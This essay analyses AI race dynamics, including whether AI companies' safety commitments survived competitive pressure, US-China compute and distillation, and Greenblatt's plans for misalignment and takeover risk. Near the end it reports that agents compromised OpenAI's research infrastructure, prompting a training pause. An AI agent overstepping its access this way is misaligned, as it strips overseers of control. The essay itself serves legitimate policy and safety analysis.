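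If people do copy their rivals more than they react to being behind, how the leader uses a longer lead may matter as much as the lead itself. A rival that loses access to chips and then sees the leader racing ahead has two reasons to cut corners, because it is behind and because the leader is racing. If the leader visibly spent the extra time on safety, only the first reason would remain. Amodei's 2025 argument for export controls included spending part of the lead on safety, but American companies have made no binding promise to do so.

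Jensen and colleagues' results suggest that a restriction is most dangerous when it leaves a rival slightly behind, because the rival may then gamble, whereas a rival that is hopelessly behind has no reason to. Nobody knows how many months' lag falls in the dangerous range, and a government that aims for a decisive handicap may achieve only a slight one.

Slowing a developer is less likely to make it cut precautions if it has few to cut. The companies with the lowest safety grades take so few visible precautions that pressure can't make them much worse. The danger is greater for a moderately careful company like OpenAI or Google, which has large safety teams and demanding tests that it could cut.

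### How far players resemble companies

The most important difference between the experiment and an AI catastrophe is that a setback in the experiment affected only the player who won, while a catastrophe would harm everyone. A company that bears only part of the harm it risks has a weaker selfish reason to be careful than those players had, so the experiment may understate the problem. But most people would hesitate much more over a choice that could kill millions than over one that could lose them a bonus of a few pounds.

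Players in an anonymous game decide alone in two minutes, while a company's leaders answer to staff who can leave and customers who may sue. Companies also release models repeatedly, so a bad reputation from one release carries over to the next. Abraham and colleagues mention that small accidents might cause a public backlash that slows a reckless developer. These pressures make companies more cautious than the players, though investors push them to be less so.

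How a race goes also seems to depend on who is playing, not just on the payoffs. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), language models played the same game and followed more extreme strategies than people had. Results from paid volunteers may therefore not carry over to executives.

Some precautions don't slow developers down. In Jensen and colleagues' model, θ can be close to zero or even negative when customers buy only products that are both safe and capable. Their example is self-driving cars. Competition would then encourage those precautions, as it may have done with reinforcement learning from human feedback. It is more likely to make developers drop precautions that customers never notice, such as months of extra testing or limits on how a company uses a model in its own research.

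Competition could also produce a careless winner without making any developer less careful. Developers disagree about how hard safety is, and those that think it is easy will spend less on it and more on performance, which improves their chance of being first. The winner is then more likely to have underestimated the problem, even if no developer knowingly neglected safety.

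## Do safety commitments last under pressure?

Making a developer more careful helps only if it is still careful when it makes its most dangerous decisions. In the earlier worked example, cutting the less careful developer's risk from 40% to 30% lowered total risk by 5 points. If the improvement has a 50% chance of lasting, the expected reduction is 2.5 points.

The same doubt weakens the case for slowing rivals. Suppose the careful developer has an even chance of abandoning its precautions, which would raise its risk from 10% to the less careful developer's 40%. Its expected risk is then 25%, so the gap between the two developers falls from 30 points to 15, and slowing the less careful one lowers total risk by 3 points instead of 6.

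Outsiders can't observe a company's values directly, but they can check what happened to its written promises when keeping them became expensive.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety. It therefore promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

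This would be a very expensive promise for any company to keep, and it became more expensive as OpenAI took on investors and large computing contracts. On April 26, 2026, the company published new principles, signed only by Altman, in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). They don't mention stopping for a rival. Altman wrote instead that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further".

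The new wording is broader in that it could cover a joint slowdown in which nobody is ahead. But it is a prediction rather than a promise, and it doesn't commit OpenAI to stop competing with anyone. In the same document, Altman promised to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but he didn't mention the missing clause.

Desmarais (2026) concluded in *OpenAI just changed its principles* that OpenAI would no longer step aside. However, OpenAI never withdrew its charter. The charter was still on the company's website after the new principles appeared, and it still included the clause about stepping aside. OpenAI therefore has two statements of its principles and hasn't explained which applies if they conflict.

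The clause would have been hard to trigger anyway, because OpenAI alone decides whether a rival is careful and close to AGI. A company is unlikely to judge a longtime competitor generously on either question. The rival also has to be close "before we do", which is hard to establish when the leading companies are only weeks apart. If OpenAI did decide to stop competing, it might face the same antitrust problems as companies that agree to slow down.

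Anthropic is the obvious test case because in 2026 it had both the top-ranked public model and the highest grade in the AI Safety Index. OpenAI's president reportedly thought an "AGI era" might be starting, yet OpenAI kept competing. It could reasonably argue that Anthropic's grade was only a C+, or that Anthropic had no clear lead. A clause this vague will nearly always leave room for such arguments.

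OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft shows how hard it is to define AGI even in a contract. Microsoft was to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes how the companies tried to make this workable. A 2023 agreement reportedly defined AGI as systems able to earn about $100 billion in profits. In October 2025, the companies agreed that a panel of independent experts would check any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. On April 27, 2026, the day after Altman's principles appeared, they announced new terms that no longer seemed to depend on AGI.

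Nobody broke that contract, because both parties agreed to change it. The charter's promise was to humanity, which can neither renegotiate nor sue.

### OpenAI's mission statement

As a charity, OpenAI had to describe its mission in its annual tax filings. This description has some legal weight, as Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, explains, because the tax authority can use it to judge whether a charity still deserves its exemption. He compared the filings for 2016 to 2024 and found these changes:

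- 2018: OpenAI removed a passage about building AI as part of a larger community and openly sharing its plans.
- 2020: It shortened "humanity as a whole" to "humanity".
- 2021: It replaced helping "the world build safe AI technology" with developing that technology itself.
- 2022: It added "safely", so that its mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity".
- 2024: It cut the statement to one sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. "Safely" disappeared, along with the claim that OpenAI was "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

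All of OpenAI's earlier filings mentioned safe AI in some form, but only those for 2022 and 2023 contained the word "safely". *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) incorrectly reports that every earlier filing contained it. OpenAI said the words had changed "to serve the same goal", which it still planned to achieve mainly by trying to build safe AGI.

The removal of "safely" is weaker evidence of a change in values than it first appears. The 2018 charter stated the mission in almost the same words as the 2024 filing, when OpenAI was also promising to step aside for a careful rival. The removal of the line about financial return is probably more informative. Investors had demanded a restructuring that would let them own shares without a cap on profits, so OpenAI could no longer claim it didn't need to earn them a return.

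The short version could still matter in a dispute. Under the 2025 agreement with the attorneys general, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission when deciding safety questions. A director who wants to delay a model now has to argue that safety is part of benefiting humanity. Most people would accept that argument, but it is easier to dispute than an explicit promise.

### DeepMind's terms with Google

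DeepMind tried to protect itself from Google before selling to it. According to Analytics India Magazine, Google promised at the time of the sale to create an ethics board to oversee the use of DeepMind's technology. Their agreement also covered what would happen if DeepMind built AGI. DeepMind got an ethics board in 2017, three years after the sale, but kept the board's membership and most other details secret, so outsiders could not tell whether it had ever restrained anyone.

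DeepMind's leaders later sought much stronger protection. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) relays a Wall Street Journal report that they had proposed a partial spinout or a legal structure like a nonprofit's. They argued that a single company shouldn't control such powerful AI. Google replied that the proposal made no sense after all the money it had put into DeepMind, and its parent company, Alphabet, ended the talks in April 2021.

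Demis Hassabis told staff on a video call that an ethics board made up mainly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work, Fudzilla (2021) reports. Two years later, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain, and put Hassabis in charge of both. This gave him more influence within Google but made it even less likely that DeepMind would become independent.

DeepMind had the most bargaining power before Google bought it, when it could still refuse to sell. Afterwards it depended on Google for money and computers, and its founders could threaten little except to resign.

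Staff have since tried to use that threat. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former employee who writes as turntrout describes trying in 2026 to hold the company to its commitment not to support autonomous weapons. At the time, the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to accept military contracts without such limits. More than 250 employees signed a petition asking Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to fight for the commitment, and turntrout wrote 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight rules.

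Dean publicly backed Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon but didn't champion the proposal, and Google's deal went ahead. Turntrout believes Dean could have stopped the deal by threatening to leave. That may be too optimistic, since nobody knows how Google would have responded, but the employees' plan depended heavily on one senior person.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, went further than any general statement of values by tying specific precautions to specific model abilities. For example, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would need stronger defenses against misuse and theft. It called these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs.

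PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's original policy, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the models' abilities exceeded what the safeguards could handle. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still promised to hold back any model that could cause a catastrophe until the company had adequate protection in place.

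Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the promise always had an exception. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor rushing toward a global catastrophe. In 2024 Anthropic widened it to cover any competitor that was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Competitors were always likely to do that, so Anthropic could probably have avoided a pause without breaking the letter of its policy. But many people thought the promise was binding, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic didn't correct them.

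Anthropic made smaller adjustments too. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that in the first year it finished one round of tests three days late and left some basic techniques out of other rounds. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, it decided that the safeguards didn't have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It argued that such thefts weren't the main danger at that level. That may be right, but outsiders should be wary when a company relaxes a standard in the same month it has to meet it.

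### The 2026 revision

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped the promise to pause. Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite. An executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. Its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had passed a threshold, so crossing one didn't persuade governments or other companies to act. The US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. And one company might not be able to achieve some of the later safeguards alone, such as protecting its models from the most capable state hackers.

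Anthropic also argued that if it paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. It gave up the promise because it expected a conflict between safety and competition, though it acknowledged that "this situation has not yet arisen".

The conflict may have been close. Under the old policy, once a model could fully automate a junior researcher's work, Anthropic would have had to produce a detailed argument that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models. On February 10 it said it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to confidently rule out that a model had reached this threshold. Two weeks later it abolished the threshold. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by its newest model, so it didn't drop the analysis entirely.

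Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to delay dangerous models in only two situations, and both concern models that can dramatically speed up AI research:

- Anthropic has a significant lead. It will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead.
- Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic will wait until its own precautions are at least as good.

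Neither applies if several companies are close together and even one is careless. People who worry about race dynamics fear this situation most, and it resembles the one in late 2026. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, but this leaves the decision to its leaders.

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments by revising the policy. Some had concluded that no AI company's safety promises were "worth the paper that they were never printed on".

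Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to view it more favorably. They had never expected Anthropic to pause, and thought it better for the company to admit that it wouldn't than to leave in place a promise it wouldn't honor. They also valued two additions: regular reports on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally, and a public "roadmap" of safety goals. They worried most that Anthropic would largely judge its own progress, and that other companies would weaken their promises without adding anything in return.

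They also describe a more interesting defense of the revision, that a demanding promise can make a company less honest. If a company has to stop work once it admits that a model has crossed a threshold, it has a strong reason to decide that the model hasn't.

### What happened when Anthropic reached the threshold

The new policy has a threshold for recursive self-improvement. Anthropic reaches it if AI could replace all of its researchers at competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects a doubling in the speed of AI progress, largely because AI is doing the research. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its share sale that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that the company based this judgment on what it expected from future models, and that Zinner found no separate announcement of it.

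This gives some support to the argument about honesty. Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold when doing so no longer obliged it to stop, though it could have waited for clearer evidence. METR had calculated from the company's private August figures that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before, just short of double, and most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking that Anthropic hadn't crossed the threshold by July.

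The new policy is more candid, but crossing the threshold now has much milder consequences. Anthropic has to pursue ambitious security projects, keep and analyze records of all its important AI development, test its models' alignment systematically, and publish risk reports for outside review. These precautions are useful, but the company can keep training while it takes them. Under the old policy, it would have had to show that its safeguards were adequate, pause, or openly invoke its exception.

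Anthropic can also redefine the threshold, and did so in April and July 2026. The July version clarified that AI progress has to be speeding up overall, so the threshold isn't met if AI merely offsets a slowdown from other causes. Anthropic said the concept had "proven difficult to operationalize", which is plausible. But the commitment offers limited protection if Anthropic can change the threshold at which it takes effect.

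### Promises that companies kept

Some safety promises have held. Anthropic put its ASL-3 safeguards into effect, including filters that block help with biological and chemical weapons, and kept them as an unconditional commitment when it rewrote the policy. It also kept its limits on military use despite government sanctions, and its promise to admit embedded evaluators.

Anthropic also met one of its nonbinding goals early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). It had planned to build, by January 2027, an internal method of finding ways around its filters that worked at least as well as the outsiders it pays to do the same, and it finished in October. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed, so the goal wasn't trivial, but it judged the result itself.

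Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that the company sometimes does good things "at substantial cost", but finds other decisions deeply disappointing.

Restraint can also hurt a developer less than expected. In November, Anthropic postponed its next model by six weeks, and it may wait longer (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Its shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Investors might react very differently to a delay of a year.

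A company can fail to keep a promise even when it means to. According to Constantin, Anthropic disclosed in August that its filters against biological weapons had been off for 11 months on conversations with contractors, affecting 133 million exchanges. Contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the public, so the danger was probably lower than if the same number of exchanges had been with the public. But the public learned of the gap only because Anthropic reported it, since nobody outside the company could have discovered it.

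### What helps a promise last

| Promise | Who outside the company could enforce it? | Cost of keeping it | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI will stop and assist a careful rival | Nobody | Its chance of building AGI first | Still in the charter, absent from the new principles |
| OpenAI's nonprofit will control the business | Two attorneys general | Harder fundraising | Kept, on new terms |
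| Microsoft loses its rights when OpenAI achieves AGI | Both parties to the contract | High for Microsoft | Both agreed to end it |
| Anthropic will pause if its safeguards are inadequate | Nobody | Falling behind rivals | Dropped |
| Anthropic will maintain ASL-3 safeguards | Nobody | Moderate | Kept, with a long gap |
| Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators | Nobody | Some secrecy and staff time | Kept so far |

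Commitments seem to last mainly when they require little sacrifice. The companies mostly kept promises that let them continue training, and dropped or avoided those that might have required them to stop. Anthropic's limits on military use are the main exception, and suggest that leaders' values can sometimes outweigh a large sacrifice. There are too few cases to separate the size of the sacrifice from the other causes, and companies may be more sincere about promises they expect to be able to keep.

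Legal force helps a commitment last if someone outside the company has both the power and the desire to enforce it. The attorneys general had both when they made OpenAI keep its nonprofit in control. Microsoft also had legal rights, but used them to get a better deal for itself. Formal authority can also fail when the staff won't accept it, as happened to OpenAI's board in November 2023.

Reputation is a weaker form of enforcement. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, signed a statement criticizing Anthropic's risk-taking the day before it sold shares to the public. The sale still set a world record. Public criticism may affect the researchers Anthropic wants to hire more than it affects investors.

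Companies have helped to spread the less demanding commitments by matching their rivals. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted policies broadly like Anthropic's within months, and by early 2026 they were among 11 companies that had done so. California, New York and the European Union then began to require developers to publish such policies. A company loses much less by following a rule when its competitors follow it too. But because many companies had copied Anthropic's policy, they also had an excuse to back away from their own when Anthropic did.

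Outside verification can reveal when a company has broken a promise, though it can't make the company keep one. It could also make conditional promises more useful. Anthropic will match its competitors' precautions only if it has strong evidence that they are taking them, and it currently has little way to get that evidence. If evaluators worked inside every leading company and could report what they found, each company could promise to slow down when the others did and have some way to tell whether they had.

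## Do slowing measures reach the intended developer?

A measure meant to slow a careless developer can slow a careful one instead. People who favor slowing AI have long warned about this. They have also warned against slowing only the leaders, because followers then catch up, leaving more companies close together at the front.

In the earlier two-developer example, slowing the less careful developer lowered total risk from 25% to 19%. If the same measure slowed the careful developer, total risk would rise to 31%. Slowing the leader can do harm even when all developers are equally careful, because in the Armstrong model a leader with a shorter lead has to drop some precautions.

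An American safety law slows American companies relative to Chinese ones, and export controls do the opposite. How much either matters depends on how large the American lead is and what sustains it.

### How far China trails

Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, runs the same tests on models from both countries. In April it found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, was about as capable overall as an OpenAI model released six months earlier. In hacking, it matched an Anthropic model released four months earlier. Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four.

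Some comparisons suggest a smaller gap. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Washington think tank SCSP, lists scores on Epoch's index of 163 for Claude Fable 5 and 158 for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, so a 5-point gap would be about four months. But progress may have been faster in 2026. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed by an average of 8 points and four months that year, and at that rate 5 points would be two and a half months.

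Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites a Stanford report that put the gap between the two countries' top models at 2.7%. A percentage like this is hard to convert into a lead in months, because many tests have become so easy that strong models get similar scores. CAISI scored the Chinese model GLM-5.2 within three points of Anthropic's Mythos Preview on three mathematics tests, but on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview 80%.

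The gap in hacking may have narrowed since then. In September, an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee concludes that people can no longer assume China is six months behind in this field. A five-month gap is only slightly shorter, though, and the report came from a competitor. Still, the Institute for Progress (IFP) had estimated in August that Chinese organizations would have a model like Mythos by the end of the year, so this part of its forecast may have come true early.

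### Why ten times the computing power buys only months

IFP estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China. Its advantage in producing that computing power is much larger, at 50 to 100 times. IFP attributes the difference to four ways in which China still gets chips:

- The US government has approved some sales, including Nvidia's H200.
- Smugglers bring in chips that it hasn't approved.
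- Factories such as TSMC's and Samsung's can make chips for companies in third countries that may be fronts for Chinese buyers, because the United States has chosen not to enforce its rules against this.
- Chinese developers rent chips abroad. The White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand.

Smuggling alone could greatly increase the computing power China adds. In a late-2025 Astral Codex Ten essay, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander cites an earlier IFP projection for 2026. It projected that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China without smuggling, but only ten times as much with smuggling at its usual rate. On those figures, smuggled chips would provide about two-thirds of China's new computing power. The agency responsible for stopping smuggling has about $50 million a year for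 the work.

Alexander thought a tenfold advantage in computing power gave a lead of one to two years. America's measured lead over China is roughly half that or less, and a likely reason is that China copies American work. Lifland and colleagues put the lead at four to eight months, but estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped advancing and left it nothing new to copy.

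IFP cites an industry estimate that stopping distillation would add about seven months to the lead, and says the best combination of policies might extend it to more than two years. Adding seven months to an eight-month lead makes 15, so tighter chip controls and other measures would have to add at least nine more to reach two years. IFP says only that a much larger advantage in computing power would add "several months", so two years looks optimistic. The seven-month estimate is also uncertain, since it most likely came from companies that want distillation stopped. SCSP warns that benchmark scores can't show how much progress comes from distillation and how much from Chinese engineers' own work.

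### Early signs of a slowdown in China

Chinese developers now face limits on both chips and distillation, and The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* describes the pressure as severe. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing unnamed people who know the companies' plans, reports that Z.ai missed its planned November release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. It also reports that the new rule on overseas data centers could push the release into 2027.

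Moonshot usually puts out a major release every six months. It expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. If each release still brought the same improvement, Moonshot would advance at half its usual speed. At that speed, a developer eight months behind the leaders would be 14 months behind a year later, provided the leaders kept their pace.

That forecast assumes a complete cutoff, but the new rule still allows smaller rentals. And if Moonshot released models less often, each one might improve more on the last. Z.ai's delay is better evidence because it has already happened, but companies miss deadlines for many reasons. Z.ai also had GLM-5.4 to offer, which it released on November 23 and says performs as well as models about three to four times larger.

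Some of the computing power that Chinese companies lose may go to American ones. The Business Times reports that Asian data center operators have started approaching American customers to replace Chinese demand. Renting an Nvidia B300 chip cost $7.72 an hour at the end of October, and the price soon fell by 7%. If American developers rent this capacity, the rule will lengthen their lead partly by speeding them up, which is a drawback for anyone who wants more time before AGI.

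Blocking distillation may not slow the least careful Chinese developers most. SCSP compiles Anthropic's allegations about how many exchanges each company collected from its Claude models:

| Developer | Alleged exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 28.8 million |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 |

If these counts show how much each company depends on Claude, better defenses would affect DeepSeek least, although it has the lowest safety grade of the Chinese companies in the AI Safety Index. But the counts may be a poor measure of dependence, because a small number of well-chosen answers might teach a model more than millions of ordinary ones. Z.ai isn't on the list, yet its model is the one reportedly delayed by these defenses.

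Chip controls also make distillation less useful. According to IFP, a small model learns less from a large one than another large model would, and a company with few chips has trouble training large models. The two measures together may therefore slow Chinese developers more than their separate effects suggest.

### Whether controls speed up China's chip industry

Nvidia's complaint that export controls help Chinese chipmakers is partly right. Even Alexander, who supports the controls, says China accelerated its own chip development after losing access to American chips. But he thinks China would have pursued its own chips anyway. It has long wanted to be self-sufficient, and it can tell its companies to keep developing chips even when better foreign ones are for sale.

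He also rejects the idea that shortages have led Chinese developers to use computing power more efficiently. When he wrote, he saw no evidence that their models needed less of it than equally capable American models. Z.ai's claim about GLM-5.4 would be evidence against his view if independent tests confirmed it.

Nobody can observe how Chinese chipmaking would have developed without the controls, but controls on chips give Chinese companies a stronger reason to make their own, while controls on chipmaking tools make it harder for them to do so. IFP credits the controls on tools with America's large production advantage, and says even China's limited output has relied on tools from the United States and its allies. The most important remaining gap in the controls is that China can still buy deep-ultraviolet immersion machines, which print fine circuits, for some of its factories. The MATCH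 Act would close that gap.

So far, the controls seem to have deprived China of much more computing power than they have led it to produce. This could change by the 2030s, when Alexander expects China to overcome its shortage.

A subtler objection is that a very large American lead might frighten China into making chips its top national priority. Alexander dismisses this as too clever, but it deserves a little more weight, because governments often spend heavily on technology when they fear falling behind. Still, as he points out, people who want a small lead to avoid alarming China can't also oppose safety laws on the grounds that the laws might shrink it.

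### What safety laws cost the American lead

Opponents of safety laws often say they would let China win. Alexander tried to estimate how much of the lead the main American proposals of 2025 would use up. They would have required large developers to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test models for catastrophic abilities and report dangerous results. His reasoning went as follows:

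1. METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that do similar testing, spend perhaps $5 million and $15 million a year. A large company might have to spend $25 million.
2. Training GPT-6 would probably cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so the testing would add at most about a thousandth.
3. People at AI companies told him that most of the cost would come from complexity, staff and delay. Including these, they suggested about 1% of training costs.
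4. The next round of laws might require outside audits and tracking of chips, adding perhaps another 1%.

A 2% increase in costs would reduce a tenfold advantage in computing power to about 9.8. If each tenfold increase in computing power adds the same amount of time to the lead, this would shorten an eight-month lead by less than 1%, or about two days. By the same method, selling China enough chips to reduce the advantage from tenfold to twofold would shorten the lead by about 70%. Alexander complains that some of the loudest opponents of safety laws, including David Sacks, have supported loosening controls on chips.

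Alexander's estimate is persuasive for the laws he considered, but we can infer little from it about the pacing proposals of 2026. Amodei's proposed waiting period might set a company back by up to two or three months with each new model, and the company couldn't shorten the wait by spending more. Alexander accepts that heavier rules could change who wins a close race. Ten rules that each added 10% to the original cost of training would double it, erasing about 30% of a lead that comes from having ten times the computing power.

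Safety laws could also lengthen American companies' lead over China. California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how they protect unreleased models from theft. Lifland and colleagues think American companies are far from able to keep out foreign governments, so China might obtain a superhuman model soon after an American company built it. If American companies slowed down and improved their security first, they might have a larger lead when it mattered most.

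### When the government restricts Anthropic

A government can also deliberately aim slowing measures at a careful developer. In 2026 the US government twice acted against Anthropic, which has the highest grade in the AI Safety Index.

The first action was defense secretary Pete Hegseth's sanctions over the company's limits on military use, which punished Anthropic for its caution.

In June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) reports that the department cited national security concerns but didn't define them. It was probably worried about hacking. Mythos Preview had found more than ten thousand flaws in networks that people believed were very secure, and IFP suggests that the government restricted the use of Mythos because too much software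 was still vulnerable. Yet Goldstein also mentions reports that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were helping the National Security Agency with cyber operations that same month.

A company under an order like this loses foreign customers. Its research could also slow if its foreign employees couldn't use the newest models, since Claude was already writing most of Anthropic's code. Despite both actions, Anthropic's models topped the public rankings again in the autumn, but a company with less money or a smaller lead might have suffered more.

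The two actions show two ways a government can slow the wrong developer. Hegseth objected to a safeguard, so a less careful company could have avoided the penalty by not having one. The Commerce Department restricted very capable models, and a rule based on capability affects the leader first. That makes sense if the most capable model is the most dangerous. But when the top companies are weeks apart, delaying one by a few months lets the others pass it, whether or not they are as careful.

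Lifland and colleagues consider how to keep officials from using a safety law against a company they dislike. They think limits on how companies use their computing power are hard to abuse, because the same limits apply to everyone and violations are fairly clear. Judgments about how much risk each company poses are easier to abuse, because nobody can prove that an assessor was biased. They still prefer risk-based limits if the government is honest and competent, since these reward companies for being safer. Equal limits on computing power protect a careful developer from a hostile government but give it no advantage over a careless one.

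The same limit can affect companies differently. Lifland and colleagues suggest requiring each company to use at least 70% of its computing power to serve outside customers. A company with many customers might already be close to that level, while one with few would have to find more customers, cut its research sharply or leave chips idle.

### Restraint that slows only the willing

Voluntary restraint tends to slow careful developers more than careless ones, because the careful ones are more likely to practice it. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April, which gave defenders time to find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had a similar model. But five months later, Z.ai's model reportedly offered similar hacking skills to anyone who downloaded it. The House Homeland Security Committee says users can remove such a model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

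Companies can share the burden of restraint by agreeing to slow down together. However, Lifland and colleagues note that if one company leaves the agreement, all the others could resume racing. In a June report that Goldstein quotes, Anthropic warned that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that a company that secretly continued during a pause "could inherit the lead".

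A law can avoid penalizing developers who are willing to slow down if it applies to every developer above a certain size or capability level. IFP proposes thresholds for the most dangerous kinds of automated AI research. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move chips and staff to safety work or to serving customers. The thresholds would slow companies based on what they do, whether or not they had promised to be careful.

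National laws are still hard to apply to foreign developers. A country could apply the same rules to every model its businesses use, but these would be hard to enforce for open-weight models. The House committee found that American companies widely use Chinese open-weight models, and that much of this use is hard to track because anyone can download a model, change it and rename it. Such a law might restrict American developers more than Chinese ones.

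Reaching developers in both countries would probably take an international agreement, with a way for each side to check the other's compliance. IFP describes devices that measure a data center's power use to infer what its chips are doing, and systems that rerun a small sample of its computations to see whether the results match what the operator declared. None of these methods is ready, and IFP says that even by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world are working on them. It proposes competitions with prizes for teams that break a mock agreement without getting caught. Without better methods, countries might have to rely on large-scale inspections or shut down data centers, and either government could easily refuse to do so.

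## How much time for technical work does each strategy buy?

Even slowing the right developers achieves little unless safety researchers gain enough time and use it well. Depending on the strategy, they could gain a few days or about ten years.

### Greenblatt's five plans

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts the possibilities by how much political will each requires. Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research and later helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. He describes what people worried about misaligned AI could do with different amounts of support:

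- Plan A: Strong international cooperation allows about ten years of heavy investment in safety, while AI advances slowly and under control.
- Plan B: The US government secures one to three years for a focused safety effort.
- Plan C: The leading company spends its own lead of two to nine months on the problem of misalignment.
- Plan D: The company won't wait, but a small team inside it gets some computing power for safety work.
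- Plan E: Almost nobody is making an effort, so the priority is to build political will.

Plans C and D both end in a "handoff", in which AI models take over AI research, including keeping their successors safe. Greenblatt expects a Plan C handoff to be quick and possibly "janky", since the company would have had only months to find out whether it could trust the models.

He puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These are personal estimates, and time explains only part of the difference. A world that could agree on Plan A would probably also have more safety researchers, better security and more careful leaders, while a careless company might waste most of the ten years.

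Greenblatt nevertheless thinks people should concentrate on Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most. That makes sense if Plan A is very unlikely, because a modest improvement to a likely outcome can be worth more than a small chance of a much better one.

The strategies for influencing who builds AGI first fit roughly onto this scale. Founding a careful developer is meant to make Plan C possible. Concerned employees can turn Plan E into Plan D and, if they persuade their leaders, Plan D into Plan C. Export controls combined with a domestic speed limit are meant to make Plan B possible, and a treaty is meant to make Plan A possible. In the autumn of 2026, public leads among the top companies lasted weeks, so unless one of them had a much longer private lead, even Plan C would have required some agreement among them.

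### OpenAI's pauses

Developers first pretrain a model to predict huge amounts of text, then use reinforcement learning to reward it for doing tasks well. A company can interrupt either stage while continuing the rest of its research, so the word "pause" is easy to misread as a halt to all research.

On July 20, 2026, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then restored the service with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), most of the reinforcement learning between July 20 and August 6 on Astra, its strongest class of models, was done to test the new safeguards.

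On August 7 OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and it restricted work on the model to more secure environments. In the reinforcement learning that OpenAI analyzed, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% in the following week. But the amount used for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decline. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

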